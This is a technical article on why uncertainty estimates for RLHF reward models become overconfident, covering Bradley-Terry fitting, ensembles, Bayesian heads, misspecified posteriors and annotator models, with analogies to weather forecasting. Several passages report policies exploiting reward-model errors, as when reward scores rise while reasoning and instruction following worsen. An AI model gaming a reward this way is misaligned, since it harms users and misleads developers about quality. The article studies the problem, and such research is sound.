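# Why reward-model uncertainty estimates become overconfident, and how weather forecasters repair the same fault

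## Reward models, forecast ensembles and what overconfidence means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Its makers show people pairs of outputs, usually two answers by a language model to the same request, and record which one each person picks. They then fit the reward model to these choices so that it gives every output a score. Finally, they train a second model, the policy, to write answers that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

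A reward model's score is an estimate from limited data, and several methods now attach an uncertainty to it. This uncertainty should be large where the score is badly wrong, but it is often small there, and training then pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates with low estimated uncertainty. Weather forecasters have dealt with a similar fault for decades. They run many forecasts and estimate uncertainty from how much the forecasts disagree, but the disagreement tends to be smaller than the error. They have ways to widen the spread of the forecasts and to test whether it is wide enough, and some of these may also work on reward models.

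### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y to y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model puts one answer 2 points ahead (88%), the loss is 0.13 if the person agrees and 2.13 if the person picks the other answer.

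The formula uses only the differences between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt therefore fits the data equally well. This is harmless when using a single model, but it makes scores from several models harder to compare.

The policy usually begins as a language model that already writes passable answers, and training moves it away from that starting point, π_ref. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

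average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give along with the objective: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, and let the reward model wrongly put one of them a single point ahead. With β = 1 the trained policy favours it by 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.5 it is 7.4 to 1, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000 to 1. The penalty limits how far an error can carry the policy, but it applies equally to good scores and bad ones. It has no information about which is which.

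### Where learned rewards are still in use

Developers now generally use a program instead of a reward model when the program can check an answer, by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without a learned reward, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training corpus and the developers did not want a reward model's noise to dominate the training signal. Most of what people ask of an assistant can't be checked this way, though. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, advises making the task checkable if at all possible and keeping learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness.

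*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour in unusual detail. The team, at Amazon, trained an open base model in eight stages and used a learned reward only in the last, partly because it is the reward most easily gamed. That stage raised the model's win rate on creative writing against a fixed rival from 39% to 53%, as judged by an AI. But the same reward model worked poorly on harder material. On one more varied set of prompts, the reward score crept up while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and the reward model could not reliably assess whether an answer met a complex set of constraints. The team notes that a higher score did not always mean a better response. Their final run nevertheless optimised the raw score, less a penalty for length, with no allowance for uncertainty.

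Many of the methods between fixed programs and learned scores use AI judges. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with outcome reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation. Its developers found the generative models harder to exploit but more variable. Some judges are also trained on comparisons, which blurs the boundary between judges and learned scores. For tasks that no program can check, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a judge trained on pairs of answers, with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss, to compare each new answer with a fixed reference. A trained reward model can still be useful alongside an off-the-shelf judge. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses both to predict which of two websites people prefer, on the reasoning that a reward model with enough data from the task can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

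### Three ways to attach an uncertainty

A standard reward model returns a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares the common methods for adding one. Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u, and treats the range from r − c·u to r + c·u as plausible, where c is a scaling factor that the user chooses.

**An ensemble.** Developers train several reward models for the same task, varying the random seed or the sample of data, and take u to be the standard deviation of their scores:

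u = √[ Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ],

where r_k is the score from member k, r̄ is the mean and K is the number of members. Five members that score an answer 2.1, 1.9, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0 have a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 0.29. Now the free constant matters. Suppose the fifth member adds 10 to all its scores for this prompt. It still predicts the same preferences, yet the spread jumps to about 4.5. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty during training that holds the scores of each pair near zero, and *RewardUQ* does the same.

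Training several large models is expensive, so many ensembles share one frozen language model and differ only in a small network on top. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trained five such networks on 18,891 comparisons by 1,819 people, then used their mean as the reward and ignored their spread. Five is a typical number, but it is small for estimating variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%, even if the members are independent draws from the right distribution.

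**Dropout** switches off a random part of a network's internal signals, ordinarily only during training. If developers leave it on afterwards and score the same answer many times, each pass gives a slightly different score. The standard deviation of these scores serves as u, by the same formula as for an ensemble. The version in *RewardUQ* calculates the reward by comparing the answer's probability under a fine-tuned language model with its probability under the same model before fine-tuning, so it needs no separate scoring network.

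**A Bayesian linear head.** In this method the language model turns prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, the embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = θᵀz. The weights θ start with a bell-shaped prior distribution centred on zero. After the comparisons are in, another bell curve approximates the posterior, and the uncertainty of a score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

The matrix H is the accumulated information. It begins as λI, the prior's contribution, and every comparison adds the term (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer. So H grows in the directions in which the compared answers differ and stays small in the others. For example, an embedding might have just two entries, length and politeness. If λ = 1 and people make 99 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit of length and not at all in politeness, the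 diagonal entries of H are 100 for length and 1 for politeness. An answer with one unit of length and no politeness then has u = 0.1, while an answer with one unit of politeness and no length has u = 1.

That calculation does not use the answers people gave. Swapping preferred and rejected in any pair leaves the term it adds to H unchanged, so 99 unanimous choices and 99 evenly split choices give the same uncertainty of 0.1. Strictly, each term should also be weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability of the choice, but *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the weight to save computation. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, dropping it overstates the information in every comparison at least fourfold. Where data outweigh the prior, this cuts u to about half its proper value or less. With an even split, the 0.1 above should have been 0.2. A larger scaling factor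 c can compensate, provided someone checks that it is large enough. Even with the weights, H depends on people's answers only through the fitted model, so it does not show whether the Bradley-Terry formula describes these people badly.

### Lack of knowledge and disagreement among people

All three methods aim at epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more or better data could reduce. Answers also vary because people disagree, and this variation is called label noise. Suppose 10,000 people compare a blunt answer with a tactful one and 6,000 prefer the tactful one. Nobody can tell what the next person will choose, and another 10,000 answers would not help, because the share is already known to within about a percentage point. If only three people had compared the answers and two preferred the tactful one, the share itself would be uncertain, and asking more people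 would settle it.

A predicted probability mixes epistemic uncertainty with label noise. Suppose every member of one ensemble gives response A a 50% chance of being preferred to response B, while in a second ensemble half the members give it 90% and half give it 10%. Both ensembles average 50%, so the predicted variance of the outcome (counted as 0 or 1) is 0.25 in each case. That variance is the sum of the variance of the members' probabilities, which measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) over the members, which measures label noise. The sum is 0 + 0.25 for the first ensemble, so all its uncertainty is label noise. It is 0.16 + 0.09 for the second, so most of its uncertainty is epistemic and more comparisons would be worth collecting.

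### The forecaster's cycle

Weather forecasters have to estimate the state of the atmosphere, which means the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid. No one can measure all of it, so forecasting centres keep an ensemble, a few dozen versions of the atmosphere that are all plausible given what is known. A computer model simulates how each version changes over some hours. The more the resulting versions differ in a given place, the less certain the forecast is there.

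Then new observations come in from weather stations, balloons and satellites. These also contain errors, so the forecaster moves each version only part of the way towards them. The fraction, called the gain, depends on the spread of the ensemble relative to the expected error of the instruments. A reading from a good thermometer in a town moves the versions a long way if they disagree by five degrees there, but hardly at all if they agree to within a tenth of a degree. The corrected versions, now closer together, are the starting point of the next forecast. Meteorologists call this data assimilation. *The Ensemble Kalman filter*, a set of course slides by Pasmans from the University of Reading, describes one of its most common forms.

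The public therefore uses the spread to judge how much to trust the forecast, and forecasters use it to decide how much to correct the forecast toward the next observation. If the spread is too small, the public trusts the forecast too much and forecasters correct it too little, and the uncorrected error carries over into the next cycle.

### What overconfidence means

An uncertainty estimate is overconfident if its spread is systematically smaller than its errors over many cases. Forecasters call an ensemble with this fault underdispersive. One large error is little evidence of overconfidence, since even a sound ensemble makes some, so the test compares averages. According to Pasmans, a sound ensemble's average variance matches its average squared error in the limit of a very large ensemble, but falls short of it in small ones. If the members of a reward ensemble typically differ by 0.3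 and their mean is typically off by 1.5, the ensemble is overconfident by a factor of five, however well it ranks the outputs.

Machine-learning papers often use "overconfidence" for a different fault, a badly calibrated preference probability. To measure calibration, researchers sort comparisons into bins by predicted probability and check each bin against what people chose. If the model predicted 90% and people agreed 75% of the time, the model is overconfident in this sense. The check is worth making, but a model can pass it perfectly even when its estimates of epistemic uncertainty are useless.

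An ensemble can have zero calibration error and zero spread and still misjudge rewards. Suppose, as an invented example, that all five members give the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 2,000 pairs. In half of the pairs, 90% of people prefer the first answer, and in the other half people are evenly divided. People choose the first answer 70% of the time overall, which matches the ensemble's prediction. But the true difference in reward is 2.2 in one half and 0 in the other, while the ensemble estimates 0.85 for every pair, a typical error of 1.1. The check on upper and lower bounds that *RewardUQ* adds would miss this, because it also compares averages within bins.

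The analogy with weather forecasting starts from the errors of 1.1 that the zero spread does not reflect. The reward model's parameters correspond to the state of the atmosphere, and comparisons correspond to observations. The Bradley-Terry formula describes how a given state produces noisy observations. A reward ensemble or a posterior over rewards then corresponds to the forecaster's ensemble. The analogy is imperfect. The atmosphere changes between observations, whereas people's preferences mostly stay the same while the policy changes and produces outputs unlike those the reward model was fitted on. Forecasters also learn within hours how wrong a forecast was. Developers of a reward model have to pay for new comparisons to find out, and even then they see only which answer someone picked, not the reward itself.

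## How Bayesian updating becomes certain of a wrong reward

Bayesian methods weight each candidate reward by how well it predicts the answers people picked. They multiply each candidate's prior probability by the probability it gave to each pick, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. The result is the reward posterior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running sum of losses, and the odds between two candidates depend only on the difference between their sums. If one candidate's loss is 0.01 lower per comparison than another's, its odds grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, after 1,000 comparisons, and by a factor of about 485 million after 2,000. The odds grow this much whether both candidates predict well or both predict badly, because the calculation compares them only with each other.

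*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example of the consequences. A statistician assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and gives the two values even odds. The coin is in fact fair, so both values are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 flips give 55 heads and 45 tails, the ten extra heads put the odds in favour of 80% at 4^10, about a million to one. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven in about 37% of runs of 100 flips, and longer runs typically give more extreme odds.

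### Where the posterior settles

The coin example has only two candidates. A reward model usually has a continuous range of them, and one setting of its parameters θ typically predicts the picks better on average than any other. If no setting describes how the data really arise, the model is misspecified. The best setting, θ*, is then called pseudo-true, and the reward it gives is the pseudo-true reward. It has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data, because

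average loss at θ = loss of a perfect predictor + KL(data ‖ model at θ),

and the first term on the right is the same for every θ. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior gathers around the candidates with the smallest divergence, even in models with infinitely many parameters. Approximate methods have the same target. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved it for variational Bayes, a popular method that replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution to save computation.

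The posterior also narrows around θ* as comparisons accumulate. Near its minimum, the average loss is roughly a parabola. If θ is a single number, moving it a distance d from θ* raises the average loss by about ½Hd², where H is the curvature at the minimum. Over n comparisons the total loss rises by ½nHd², so the posterior probability falls off as e^(−½nHd²). This is a bell curve with variance 1/(nH), so four times as many comparisons halve its width. A bad fit would show up in the height of the minimum, but that height adds the same amount to every candidate's loss and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

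### Two groups of annotators and one reward

Take an invented case in which 10,000 people each compare a tactful answer A with a blunt answer B. For 60% of them the reward gap, A's reward minus B's, is +2, and they pick A with a probability of 88.1%. For the other 40% the gap is −2, and they pick A with a probability of 11.9%. The developers fit one reward for everyone. A's expected share of the picks is

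0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576,

so the fitted gap is ln(0.576 / 0.424), or 0.307 without rounding. The curvature H is 0.576 × 0.424 = 0.244, and the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(10,000 × 0.244) = 0.020.

The average gap among these people is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. This is 4.6 standard deviations from the fitted value of about 0.3, and the posterior gives a gap of 0.4 or more a probability of about two in a million. No annotator has a gap close to 0.3. Most have a gap of 2, but after only 100 comparisons the odds against that value are typically in the trillions.

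The score of 0.307 correctly predicts that a randomly chosen person picks A 57.6% of the time. But developers use the score to measure how much better A is, which the fit does not estimate. If they train a policy with the penalty weight β at 0.1, and A and B start out equally likely, the policy ends up favouring A by about 22 to 1 for every user, including those who clearly prefer B.

The fitted gap can also have the wrong sign. If the minority has a stronger preference, with a gap of −4 instead of −2, the average gap becomes −0.4, in favour of B. A still wins 53.6% of comparisons, because each annotator gets one vote regardless of how strong their preference is. The fitted gap is +0.14, again with a standard deviation of 0.020, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on A being better.

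More comparisons of this kind would not expose the mistake. If each person answers once, a population in which everybody has a gap of 0.307 would give exactly the same picks as the 60/40 population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this as a general limit. It reports that Qin and colleagues showed that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

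Adding a third answer, C, does make the totals differ from what a single reward would produce. Let C be blunter than B by as much as B is blunter than A, so that each person's gap between A and C is +4 or −4. People pick A over B 57.6% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 59.6% of the time. In log-odds these shares are 0.307, 0.307 and 0.390. With a single reward, the third number would be the sum of the first two, 0.614. According to the test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. Here they sum to 0.224.

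The developers can still fit a reward, but the result depends on which pairs they show. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted gap between A and C is 0.614, which implies that 64.9% of people would pick A over C. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted gap falls to 0.466, or 61.4%. With 10,000 independent labels per pair, the standard deviation of this second gap is 0.017, so the true log-odds of 0.390 are more than four standard deviations away. Each gap is pseudo-true, meaning that it is the best fit to its own mixture of comparisons. If a policy later writes a different mixture of answers, it is still scored by the reward fitted to the original comparisons.

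### The width of the posterior and the size of the real error

So far the centre was wrong. The width can be wrong as well, and the standard result here is the misspecified Bernstein–von Mises theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. The original theorem concerns correct models. It implies that with enough data the posterior is close to a bell curve around the best-fitting estimate, with a width that matches the estimate's real sampling error. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that in a misspecified model the bell curve survives and the match does not. With n observations,

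posterior covariance ≈ H⁻¹ / n,

real sampling covariance ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n.

The second line describes how much the estimate would vary if the developers collected the whole dataset again from scratch. Both matrices refer to the pseudo-true value θ*:

- H is the average curvature of the loss per observation, the quantity in the parabola above. (The H of the Bayesian linear head was a total over all comparisons, not an average.)
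- J is the variance of the score, which is the slope of one observation's log-probability with respect to θ. Each observation pulls the estimate in some direction, and J measures how much the pulls vary.

The first formula gives the posterior's width, which depends only on how steeply the total loss rises away from its minimum, measured by the curvature H. The second gives the estimate's real error, which depends on how far random pulls displace that minimum. The average pull has variance J/n, and dividing a pull by H gives the displacement, so the displacement's variance has H⁻¹ on each side of J. The second formula reduces to the first when J equals H, which is true in a correct model but need not be true in a misspecified one.

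Kleijn and van der Vaart's example has one parameter, the mean of some measurements. The statistician assumes that their variance is 1, so H = 1, while their real variance σ² equals J. If σ² is 4, the posterior is half as wide as it should be, and an interval that should contain the mean 95% of the time does so 67% of the time. If σ² is 0.25, the posterior is twice as wide as it should be, and the interval almost always contains the mean. Misspecification therefore does not always cause overconfidence. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, proved a version of the result that does not require independent observations, and also note that the posterior variance can be larger than the real one, equal to it or smaller.

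More data do not close the gap, because both formulas shrink as 1/n and their ratio stays the same. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) makes this point and reports four simulation studies of models common in psychology. Luo and Ji generated data with more extreme values than the models assumed and with noise that depended on the inputs, as real behavioural data often have. The posterior standard deviation was substantially too small in every one of these settings, but it agreed with the error measured by resampling when the model was correct.

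For the two groups of annotators, the score for one comparison with a fitted probability p is 1 − p if the person picks A and −p otherwise. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is also H. With one answer from each of 10,000 randomly chosen people, J and H are both 0.244, so the posterior's width is exactly right and only its centre is wrong. If the developers repeated the study many times, the fitted gap would scatter around 0.307 with a standard deviation of 0.020.

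### Ten labels from each person

Developers rarely recruit a new person for every comparison. Suppose 1,000 annotators, drawn at random from the same population, each label ten pairs of a tactful and a blunt answer. This still gives 10,000 labels, and a posterior that treats them as independent still has a standard deviation of 0.020.

But the labels are not independent. Someone who picked the tactful answer once will probably do so again. The covariance between two answers by one person is the variance of people's individual probabilities, 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.881 − 0.119)² = 0.139. Divided by the variance of a single answer, 0.244, this gives a correlation of 0.57. The variance of one person's ten answers added together is

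10 × 0.244 + 90 × 0.139 = 15.0,

where 90 is the number of ordered pairs among ten answers. Independent answers would have given 2.4. So J is 1.50 per label while H is still 0.244, and the real standard deviation of the fitted gap is √(1.50 / (0.244² × 10,000)) = 0.050. The 10,000 labels carry as much information as about 1,630 independent ones.

Luo and Ji state that when data come in clusters, the calculation has to treat the clusters, here the annotators, as the independent units. If it treats each label as independent instead, asking the same people more questions makes the posterior more overconfident. At 100 labels each, the posterior narrows to 0.006, but the real error hardly changes because most of it comes from which 1,000 people happened to be sampled.

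| Who gives the labels | Posterior standard deviation | Real standard deviation | How often a 95% interval contains 0.307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random people, one label each | 0.020 | 0.020 | 95% |
| 1,000 random people, ten labels each | 0.020 | 0.050 | 57% |
| 1,000 random people, 100 labels each | 0.006 | 0.048 | 20% |
| Exactly 6,000 people from the majority and 4,000 from the minority, one label each | 0.020 | 0.013 | 99.7% |

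In the last row, the posterior is too wide. If the developers could recruit by quota, the mix of people would no longer vary from one dataset to the next, but the posterior would still include that variation as a source of error.

The wrong centre and the dependent labels need different fixes. Recruiting more annotators reduces the real error, and counting by annotator instead of by label corrects the reported width, but neither moves the centre. With 10,000 annotators, ten labels each and a correctly calculated width, the standard deviation would be 0.016, and the average gap of 0.4 would be almost six standard deviations from the centre of 0.307. A sandwich variance, which puts the observed J into the second formula, correctly estimates the error around 0.307 but doesn't measure the distance from 0.307 to 0.4. To reduce that distance, developers need a model that allows for more than one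 kind of annotator. Most people in this example would pick the tactful answer either about nine times in ten or about once in ten, so repeated labels could help, but only if the developers record who gave each label.

### A regression in which the posterior goes astray

The theorem describes the posterior once it has concentrated near the pseudo-true value. Grünwald and van Ommen showed that this concentration can take far longer than experience with correct models would suggest. Their experiments used linear regression, which models a number Y as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise.

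They generated Y as 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The Bayesian method could use up to 50 inputs, and its prior favored models with few. In the control experiment, the noise had variance 1/40 at every data point, as the model assumed. In the other experiment, a fair coin flip determined whether each point had the usual inputs and noise of variance 1/20, or was exactly zero in every input and in Y, with no noise. The average noise variance was 1/40 in both experiments. The correct weights were also available to the method in both, and the model's only false assumption in the second was that the noise variance is the same at every point.

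The extra points lie exactly on the correct line, but adding them shifted the posterior to models with far too many inputs. In the control experiment, without those points, the posterior did very well at both predicting and estimating its own error. With them, up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model. Its errors were also larger than it implied, which is overconfidence in the sense used for ensembles. The posterior recovered with much more data, but recovery took longer when 100 inputs were available instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, which their experiments indicate but do not prove. Grünwald and Langford have proved that such permanent failure occurs in a more artificial classification problem.

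A posterior predicts by averaging the predictions of many candidates, and the average can have a shape that no single candidate has. Here, each candidate assumes constant noise. A candidate with many inputs can fit the noisy points closely and so arrive at a small noise variance. Its predictions are then very sharp when all inputs are zero, as they should be. Elsewhere, uncertainty about its many weights widens the prediction and partly compensates for its errors. The average over such candidates therefore behaves as if the noise depended on the inputs. Its log-loss improves more on the noiseless half of the data than it worsens on the other half, so Bayesian updating favors it even though its estimate of the line is poor.

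Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the averaged prediction has a lower log-loss than the best single candidate, as it did here. By about the 90th data point, the averaged prediction was so far ahead that the probability of such a lead would have been below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion, if the model and prior had been right. A lead that large is a warning that the model is wrong. Their remedy, called tempering, is to make each data point count for less.

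The failure persisted with a single model of 50 inputs and with most other priors they tried. Cross-validation and two standard selection criteria also had severe problems. The effect was smaller when the easy points were near zero instead of exactly at zero. They called the design "very 'evilly chosen'", and real data have so far shown much milder effects. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019), tempered Bayesian regression had a lower squared error than ordinary Bayesian regression, by 2% on temperatures in Seattle and 5% on air pollution in London.

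The lesson for preference models is weaker than the regression result suggests, because a comparison has only two outcomes. The probability of picking A also determines the variance of the outcome, so the model has no separate noise level to misestimate. The counterpart of a noiseless point at zero would be a pair of answers with identical embeddings. Under a linear reward, every candidate gives each answer in such a pair a 50% chance of being picked, so the comparison doesn't change the odds between candidates.

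De Heide and colleagues reported a failure in Bayesian logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. Their experiment is not evidence about wrong models, because the model they used could fit the true distribution exactly. They used 25 inputs and labels that depended on a hidden random quantity, which they set to zero in about half the cases. The hidden quantity was symmetric around zero and otherwise unrelated to the inputs, so each label was a fair coin flip whatever the inputs were, which is what a logistic model predicts when all its weights are zero. Ordinary updating predicted substantially worse than a version that gave each data point one eighth of its usual weight, probably because that version stayed closer to a prior already centred on the right answer.

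Grünwald and van Ommen trace the regression failure partly to models that are not closed under averaging, and Bradley-Terry models share this property. In the example with answers A, B and C, no single reward reproduces the three shares of 57.6%, 57.6% and 59.6%, but averaging the predictions of the majority's reward, weighted 60%, and the minority's, weighted 40%, reproduces them perfectly. With three answers and thousands of labels, this does no lasting harm because each of those two rewards fits the whole dataset badly and the posterior soon gives them little weight. A reward model with thousands of embedding dimensions and few comparisons in most of them allows many more such averages. None of these experiments used preference data, so it is unknown how long a reward posterior of that size would take to settle.

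## Wrong assumptions about the people who give the preferences

To learn a reward from people's choices, developers need a rule for how a reward leads to a choice. The usual rule gives option c, out of a set C of options, the probability

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)), with the sum over every c′ in C.

The constant β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the best. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule assumes that people's mistakes are random, which researchers call noisily rational choice. It also assumes that the learner knows which options people had, that people's judgement stays the same, and that one reward describes everyone's preferences.

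If one of these assumptions is false, the posterior can have the wrong centre, the wrong width or both. The centre is wrong if the pseudo-true reward differs from the reward people actually hold. The width is wrong if it doesn't match how much the estimate would vary between datasets. With enough data, a wrong centre causes overconfidence even if the width is right, because the posterior keeps narrowing while the error stays the same.

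### Mistakes that are not random

People also make systematic mistakes, such as overvaluing rewards that come soon. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of human choice has to be. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between people's real choices and the model's predictions. Their method returns a single best estimate of the reward, so their results don't cover the uncertainty around that estimate.

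Their first theorem covers tasks in which people choose from a continuous range of actions. It shows that, for any dataset, a person's behavior could diverge from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and the learner could still get that person's reward badly wrong. The squared error would be more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

In the proof, this person has a quirk at exactly the actions in the dataset. In one example, actions run from 0 to 1 and a parameter θ determines whether high or low ones are better. The person behaves as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, when they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny window around the action the learner happened to observe. If that action is 0.9, a learner using the model infers a high θ, although the observation is overwhelming evidence for a θ near 0. A window one trillionth wide would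 attract only about 0.1% of the person's choices, so the divergence from the model stays small. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem excludes such quirks. It requires the log-probability of every choice to curve downwards, as a function of the reward parameters, by at least some constant c. Then

average squared error of the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL.

With unlimited data, the fitted reward is at the bottom of the model's average-loss curve, where the loss still can't be lower than a perfect predictor's. The loss at the true reward exceeds a perfect predictor's by the KL divergence, so it is at most that far above the bottom. The curve rises by at least ½cd² at distance d from the bottom, so if d is the error in the fitted reward, d² is at most 2·KL/c. With c = 0.2 and a divergence of 0.01, the error is at most 0.32. Cutting the divergence to a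 quarter halves this bound.

For a Bradley-Terry model the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but only 0.018 for a reward gap of 4, so the guarantee is weak where people nearly always agree. A single comparison also has no curvature in directions where the two answers don't differ. The argument still works if the whole dataset covers every direction, but the dataset for a reward model with thousands of embedding dimensions may not.

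In experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated several biases in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. Then they moved the assumed model of the player step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and no small model error led to a very inaccurate one. This is good evidence that better models of people lead to better estimates of the reward, though the test with real players had only one unknown parameter, the position of the pad.

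Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied whole posteriors. They simulated people with various biases in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 candidate rewards, and scored each posterior by the probability it gave to the true reward. They found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality could be worse than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. In those cases the posterior had moved probability away from the true reward, so its centre was wrong and it was too narrow to reflect the error. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further off. A learner that assumes the person looked ahead concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

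In many cases, the learner still did much better with the right type of bias and the wrong strength than it did by assuming noisy rationality. When the learner modeled a bias correctly, the bias could even make the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about which reward was the true one. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, which raised the typical probability of the true reward from 25% to about 50%.

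### Options the person never considered

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet after overlooking a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer the flashy packet by 2 points or the cheap one by 2 points. Each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by e², or 7.4, so after four purchases they are about 3,000 to 1. But if the shopper only ever noticed the flashy packet, the purchases are no evidence of preference and the odds should still be even, so the robot's estimate is both centred in the wrong place and too narrow.

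Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grid worlds, where a person demonstrated a path and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. They compared each posterior with that of a robot that knew the real options. The mistake typically did not change the robot's behaviour, except when the person could not take the best path and had some options that the robot did not know about. The average loss of reward was then 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 when the robot's set included all of the person's options and some imaginary ones. In the worst cases, the person's path was worse than every alternative the robot knew of, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

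Freedman and colleagues' result on width is harder to accept. They report that robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and robots that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. The peanut example and a more general argument both suggest the opposite. If people always take the best option, each extra option they seem to have rejected rules out more rewards, which narrows the posterior. They also suggest that a mistake can improve the robot's behaviour by making it more confident of the true reward, and the mistake that tended to help was assuming too many options. Their measure of confidence may therefore have its sign reversed.

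Developers who collect preference data know which two answers they showed an annotator, but not what the annotator paid attention to. In a Bayesian linear head, comparisons between answers that differ in accuracy narrow the posterior on the accuracy weight even if no annotator checked the facts. The posterior ends up narrow and centred near zero, which suggests that people don't care about accuracy.

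*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about its distance from people. The method keeps the posterior for features the person taught well and makes it flat for neglected ones. The robot then asks the person to compare two paths and explains which features to focus on. In simulation, the corrected starting distribution improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask few questions. In a user study, the correction and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward.

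### People who change their minds

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a person who was still learning a task by trial and error. An algorithm tried to infer the person's reward from 25 candidates, each with a starting probability of 4%, and assumed that the person's behaviour was stable. After 181 attempts, its posterior probability for the true reward averaged barely above 4% over 150 runs.

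A posterior that stayed flat would also give the true reward a probability of 4%, so this average alone does not show overconfidence. But the odds between candidate rewards tend to grow exponentially with the data, so after 181 attempts most posteriors had probably concentrated on a wrong reward, which would make them both centred in the wrong place and too narrow. A roughly correct model of the learning process did much better. In one set of runs with a parameter set wrongly, it gave the true reward at least 20% across most of that parameter's range. Inference was worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of giving people a trial period before data collection begins.

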